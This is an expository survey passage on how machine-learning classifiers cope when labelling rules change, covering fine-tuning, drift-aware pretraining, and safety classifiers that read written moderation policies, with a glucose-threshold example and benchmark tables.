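Fine-tuning on labels made under the old rule tends to entrench that rule. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on three collections of political texts, then swapped the category definitions in the prompt. In all six combinations of model and collection, fine-tuning made the model more likely to keep using the original labels, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Changing the labels on examples in the prompt did redirect predictions. As in the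 flipped-label tests, the categories swapped names but kept the same boundaries.

A system can also depend on more labels than its prompt contains. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues' system retrieved the most similar labelled training texts and put them in the prompt. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, 20 such examples raised the F1 score of Mistral-7B from 0.55 to 0.77. Randomly chosen examples lowered the scores. On the two tasks with large gains, taking the most common label among the retrieved texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. After a rule change, the developer would therefore need to relabel much of the training collection, not just 20 texts.

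### Pretraining on rules that change

Developers can also include changing rules in pretraining. Prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN are already trained on synthetic tables that each follow a different rule, but in the standard version the rule stays the same within a table.

In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained TabPFN on tables that were each generated from a structural causal model that changed over time. A structural causal model is a network of variables, each calculated from its causes and some random noise. A separate network gradually changed the strength of some of the links between variables. TabPFN received the earlier rows with their labels and dates, and had to predict the labels of later rows. Depending on which links changed, the tables contained covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture.

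The researchers tested the result on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets. The table gives the scores for periods later than the training data:

| Test data | Accuracy, strongest rival | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | AUC, strongest rival | AUC, Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Real | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| All | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.832 |

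Most of the improvement was on synthetic data, where the shifts were stronger. On real data, the gain in AUC was well within the margin of error, although calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.062. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may be more complex than their simulated ones, and that the method does not scale to large tables.

This model needs no labels from the new period, but the rule has to change along a trend. If a clinic lowered its glucose cut-off by 2 mg/dL every year, the model could predict next year's cut-off from the old records. The ADA's change in 2003 was a single jump from 110 to 100 mg/dL, which nobody could have extrapolated from earlier diagnoses. The developer would have needed either new labels or the new guideline.

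Half of the synthetic tables for *TAFFY*, a model by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), combine rows from up to four related settings rather than follow one setting through time. Some settings differ through label shift, covariate shift or a change in P(X|Y). In others, the researchers change how variables other than the label are generated. They never directly change how the label is generated from its causes, so the tables do not include concept shift in the strict sense. P(Y|X) can still change, for example when the inputs include effects of the label.

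TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11 benchmark collections, against about 20 other methods. In a separate comparison with four fixed methods, mixing settings within each table improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17, and changes to the network improved it to 2.07. Spreading the same variety across separate tables worked less well. But these benchmarks don't test what happens when the rule changes after training, and ranks don't show how much accuracy improved.

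TAFFY's input also doesn't identify the setting each row came from. If its input table combined ADA and WHO records without naming the clinics, its best output for a reading of 104 would again be the share of those readings labeled "prediabetic".

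## Can a pretrained model be told which labelling rule applies?

Text on the web records many conventions, often with clues to who follows them. For example, a medical guideline names the organization that issued it, and a discussion forum may publish the rules its moderators enforce. A model pretrained on such text may have learned several labelling rules for the same task. If so, a developer might be able to adapt the model to a clinic that follows WHO by telling it to use WHO's rule, without collecting any new labels.

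The possibility of telling a model which labelling rule applies is a serious objection to the argument that pretraining can't deal with concept shift, but it doesn't contradict the disagreement bound. A context variable, C, is information beyond the input X that determines which rule applies, such as the hospital, country or written policy. A model that receives only X can at best learn P(Y|X), which mixes the rules, as happened with the pooled glucose records.

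A model that also receives C can learn P(Y|X, C) instead. "104, ADA" and "104, WHO" are then different inputs, so the lower limit on the sum of the two errors is zero.

A limit of zero shows only that success is possible. The model still has to learn the rule and apply it even when it differs from the usual one.

### One item under two policies

The most direct way to supply C is to put a written policy in the prompt. A language model processes the policy and the item as a single text, so the policy's wording can change which features of the item affect the answer. This appeals to companies that moderate online content because they could change a rule by editing a document instead of collecting labels and retraining.

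OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models trained to reason through a supplied policy before labelling a text. In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and succeeded on a text only if its labels were right under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the same model before this training and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. This strict scoring understates accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would succeed on about 47% of texts. But OpenAI gives no separate figure for texts whose label depends on the policy, and those are the texts that matter for concept shift.

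*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly for images. One policy might allow nudity in medical education, while a strict family policy blocks it everywhere. Each pair of test prompts contains the same image but different policies, so that the correct answer changes from "allow" to "block". A model gets credit only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero, however well it recognises risky images.

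| Model | F1 on all prompts | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner, a specialized safety model like Llama Guard, had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. A standard score such as F1 can therefore hide a failure to follow the policy. The labels are imperfect because software described each image and fixed rules turned the descriptions into labels. People who answered the same questions matched the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

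For text, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that each one broke, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to read policies, changed its verdict correctly in only 36%. The 64% may overstate Qwen3-4B's ability, because its F1 with the full policy was just 26.9%, so it missed many violations to begin with. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules without changing their content, which should make no difference, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%.

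### Familiar names and default readings

A model may also interpret a category by its name and ignore the definition it is given. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the category definitions, Mistral-7B without fine-tuning followed the new ones for only 3% to 13% of the political texts, depending on the collection, and kept the original label for 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither, so reliance on the usual meaning explains only some of its errors.

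This test is unusually hard because the names contradict the definitions. But *Codebook LLMs* (2024) reports that two similar models also did worse when uninformative names replaced the original ones, which suggests that they had relied on the names to understand the categories.

Larger and newer models have done better with a policy that doesn't contradict familiar names. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5.6 had 0.41 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 2.7% of the sample broke the rules, so these scores depend on about 27 posts. The models flagged far too many posts when given only short definitions of the categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved that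 number and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Llama Guard 4 responded much less to the policy. Its F1 was 0.14 under the safety categories it had learned in training and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one fixed set of categories seems to have made the model harder to redirect. But the experiment did not test a change from one platform's policy to another's, and Majumdar and colleagues leave the effect of policy changes open.

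### Training on contradictory policies

Developers can build training data that a model cannot label accurately without reading the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CoPE* by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same texts under contradictory policies. One hate-speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. The same text can then be labelled "violation" in one training example and "no violation" in another. By the disagreement bound, a model that ignored the policy would make many errors on these examples, so training pushes it to use the policy's wording.

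On policies and texts kept out of training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. For harassment, CoPE's F1 was only 73%, though GPT-4o's was 30%. These scores don't measure how often CoPE was right about the texts whose label changed.

The method works only for policies that leave little room for interpretation. Chakrabarti and colleagues require an F1 of at least 0.9 between two readings of a policy. They describe this as agreement between human readers, but they mostly measured it by having a GPT-4-based tool label the same texts under two wordings of the policy, with people reviewing the cases where the labels differed. A policy could pass this test because GPT-4 misread both wordings in the same way.

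PolicyShiftGuard, the best model in the image test, learned from pairs of policies for the same image. Its training included this penalty:

penalty = max(0, margin − [block score under the blocking policy − block score under the allowing policy])

The penalty is zero only when the model scores "block" higher under the blocking policy than under the other policy, by at least the chosen margin. Recognising a risky image is not enough, because this would raise both scores equally. Without the penalty, the F1 of the larger version fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though it still trained on the additional examples. With the penalty, the model answered 70.4% of pairs correctly on policies it had not seen in training. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the developers edit the rules and relabel the same content. The paper's reason is that a model may learn a shortcut from surface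 patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a new judgement.

Such training uses many labels, but a company doesn't have to collect them again for each new policy, because the model learns to apply written rules in general and the prompt supplies the particular rule.

### Naming a person, place or institution

A prompt can also name the source of the rule without quoting it. "Use the ADA's definition" is shorter than the full criteria, but it works only if the model can recall them correctly. The ADA lowered its threshold from 110 to 100 in 2003, so a model trained on old and new documents may recall either number unless the prompt states the right one.

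Some context names, such as "annotator 17", mean nothing outside the dataset. The model can learn what such a name implies only from that person's earlier labels, and it has no information about annotator 18 until that person has labelled something. With enough labels from each source, however, separating the sources can work well. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons. Choosing between the two models amounts to setting C, and each was better by its own standard than the model trained on both sets together.

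Demographic details are easier to collect than a person's past labels, but they may be weak predictors of which rule that person follows. Nationality, for example, explained only a little of the disagreement in the five-country study of hate speech.

Descriptions of places face a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues added Wikipedia text about each US state's economy to the fine-tuned models, which raised the F1 score for predicting public health insurance by 1.4 points on average, and by 1.7 points for the 500 pairs of states with the largest changes in P(Y|X). The gain is small, but the text was only an indirect clue to the labelling rule because it described the states' economies rather than their eligibility rules.

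### Guessing the rule from clues

When nobody names the rule, a model may infer it from the surrounding text. Suppose that 70% of clinics follow the ADA and 30% follow WHO, and that each patient's record shows the unit in which the laboratory reported the glucose value. Suppose also that 90% of ADA clinics use mg/dL and 10% use mmol/L, while 20% of WHO clinics use mg/dL and 80% use mmol/L. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record in mmol/L comes from a WHO clinic is:

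0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

A record in mg/dL has about a 91% chance of coming from an ADA clinic, so the model should apply the WHO rule to records in mmol/L and the ADA rule to the rest.

The disagreement bound shows how much such a clue can help. If z is the clue, and it is unrelated to a patient's reading within each group of clinics, then:

error(h, A) + error(h, B) ≥ q × the sum over all z of min(P(z|A), P(z|B))

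Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so when the rules disagree on 20% of patients, the clue lowers the limit from 20% to 6%. A model that follows the clue reaches this limit, with an average error of 2% at ADA clinics and 4% at WHO clinics.

These averages hide a serious failure at some clinics. At a WHO clinic that reports in mg/dL, the model mislabels every patient in the disputed band, who make up 20% of the clinic's patients. It would repeat this mistake every day, and nothing in the records would reveal it. Naming the guideline in the prompt would prevent this.

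A large batch of unlabelled cases helps only if it contains such clues. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* that when the inputs have the same distribution under two equally likely rules, any guess about which rule applies based on unlabelled inputs alone is wrong half the time. If one rule is more likely, the best strategy is to choose it every time, so a model that defaults to the most common rule may be making the best available guess.

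### A revised definition and four new examples

Lamaakal and colleagues also tested what a written definition adds when images stay the same and their labels change. They used four image collections with detailed annotations and changed the rules that turn the annotations into labels. In some tests, they split a category such as "vehicle" into "car" and "truck". In others, which are the closest to a changed glucose threshold, they kept the names of bird categories but changed the features that defined them, such as wing colour or bill shape.

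Their method, SemReWrite, receives the old and new definitions, unlabelled images and, in the main test, four images with new labels for each changed concept. It first uses the definitions and the new labels to estimate how likely it is that each image's label has changed. This gives a number a(x) between 0 and 1, which controls how much the method alters the pretrained model's representation of the image, h(x):

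new representation = h(x) + a(x) × learned correction

The method then rescales the result to a standard length. An image that the revision probably doesn't affect has an a(x) near 0, so its representation stays nearly the same. Additional training terms preserve the old answers that are still valid and suppress those that are now wrong.

The main measure, the Selective Revision Score, combines accuracy on images whose label changed, R, with accuracy on images whose label stayed the same, S:

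score = 2RS / (R + S)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. With CLIP as the pretrained model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, changed labels | Accuracy, unchanged labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 51.6% | 94.2% | 66.7 |
| Old model with new definitions | 65.8% | 92.5% | 76.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7% | 80.1% | 82.3 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 83.6% | 84.9% | 84.2 |
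| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 91.1 |

The new definitions helped without any new labels, but the model still misclassified about a third of the images whose label had changed. Four new labels per concept helped much more. SemReWrite beat full fine-tuning by only 4.2 points on images whose label had changed but by 13.3 points on the others, so its main advantage was that it preserved more of the model's earlier accuracy.

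Not all of that advantage comes from the written definition. Removing the explicit comparison of old and new definitions lowered the score only to 87.3, while removing the step that decides which images to alter lowered it to 84.9, about the same as LoRA.

The old model's 51.6% accuracy on images whose label has changed is also puzzling, because a model that still follows the old definitions should get nearly all of them wrong. Mistakes in applying the old rule are unlikely to explain this, because the model was 94.2% accurate on the unchanged images. The figures are useful for comparing methods, but they may overstate how much of a new rule each method learned.

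Paraphrasing the definition lowered accuracy on the changed images by less than a point, but removing important details lowered it from 88.9% to 77.6%. Even a clear definition can depend on something the image doesn't show. Lamaakal and colleagues give the example of separating commercial from private vehicles by their legal registration. The model would then need the registration record as well as the rule.

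### Cases that a policy leaves open

Written policies often omit part of the rule that people apply. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of instructions for labelling political texts, notes that an independent annotator, and especially a language model given no examples, depends heavily on what the document specifies. The people who produced the original labels may have shared an unwritten understanding. Similarly, Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules that its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use the rules of Hive, whose software automates some of the labels.

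Adding detail helps, but long policies still leave some cases open. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and about 26,000 in Meta's. Even with Bluesky's full policy, two models sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. One tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision across a range of disagreements, and they agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.27). Most posts were much easier, since the people who labelled the whole collection agreed far more often (kappa 0.81).

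When careful readers disagree in this way, the policy may not determine a single correct label, in which case a better model cannot find one. The company can clarify the policy, send such posts to a person, or collect decisions that set a precedent. In some cases it may still prefer to train a dedicated classifier, since OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than models that read the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents policy-reading models as suitable when developers have too few labelled samples and can accept slower answers.

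A policy can have no gaps and still be the wrong one to use. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that, for training CoPE, it doesn't matter whether a policy's answers are wise, as long as they are clear. A clinic could change one line of its prompt from the ADA's threshold to WHO's, and the model might be equally accurate under both. A model may be able to explain why the two organizations chose different thresholds, but the people accountable for the clinic's patients have to decide which one to follow.
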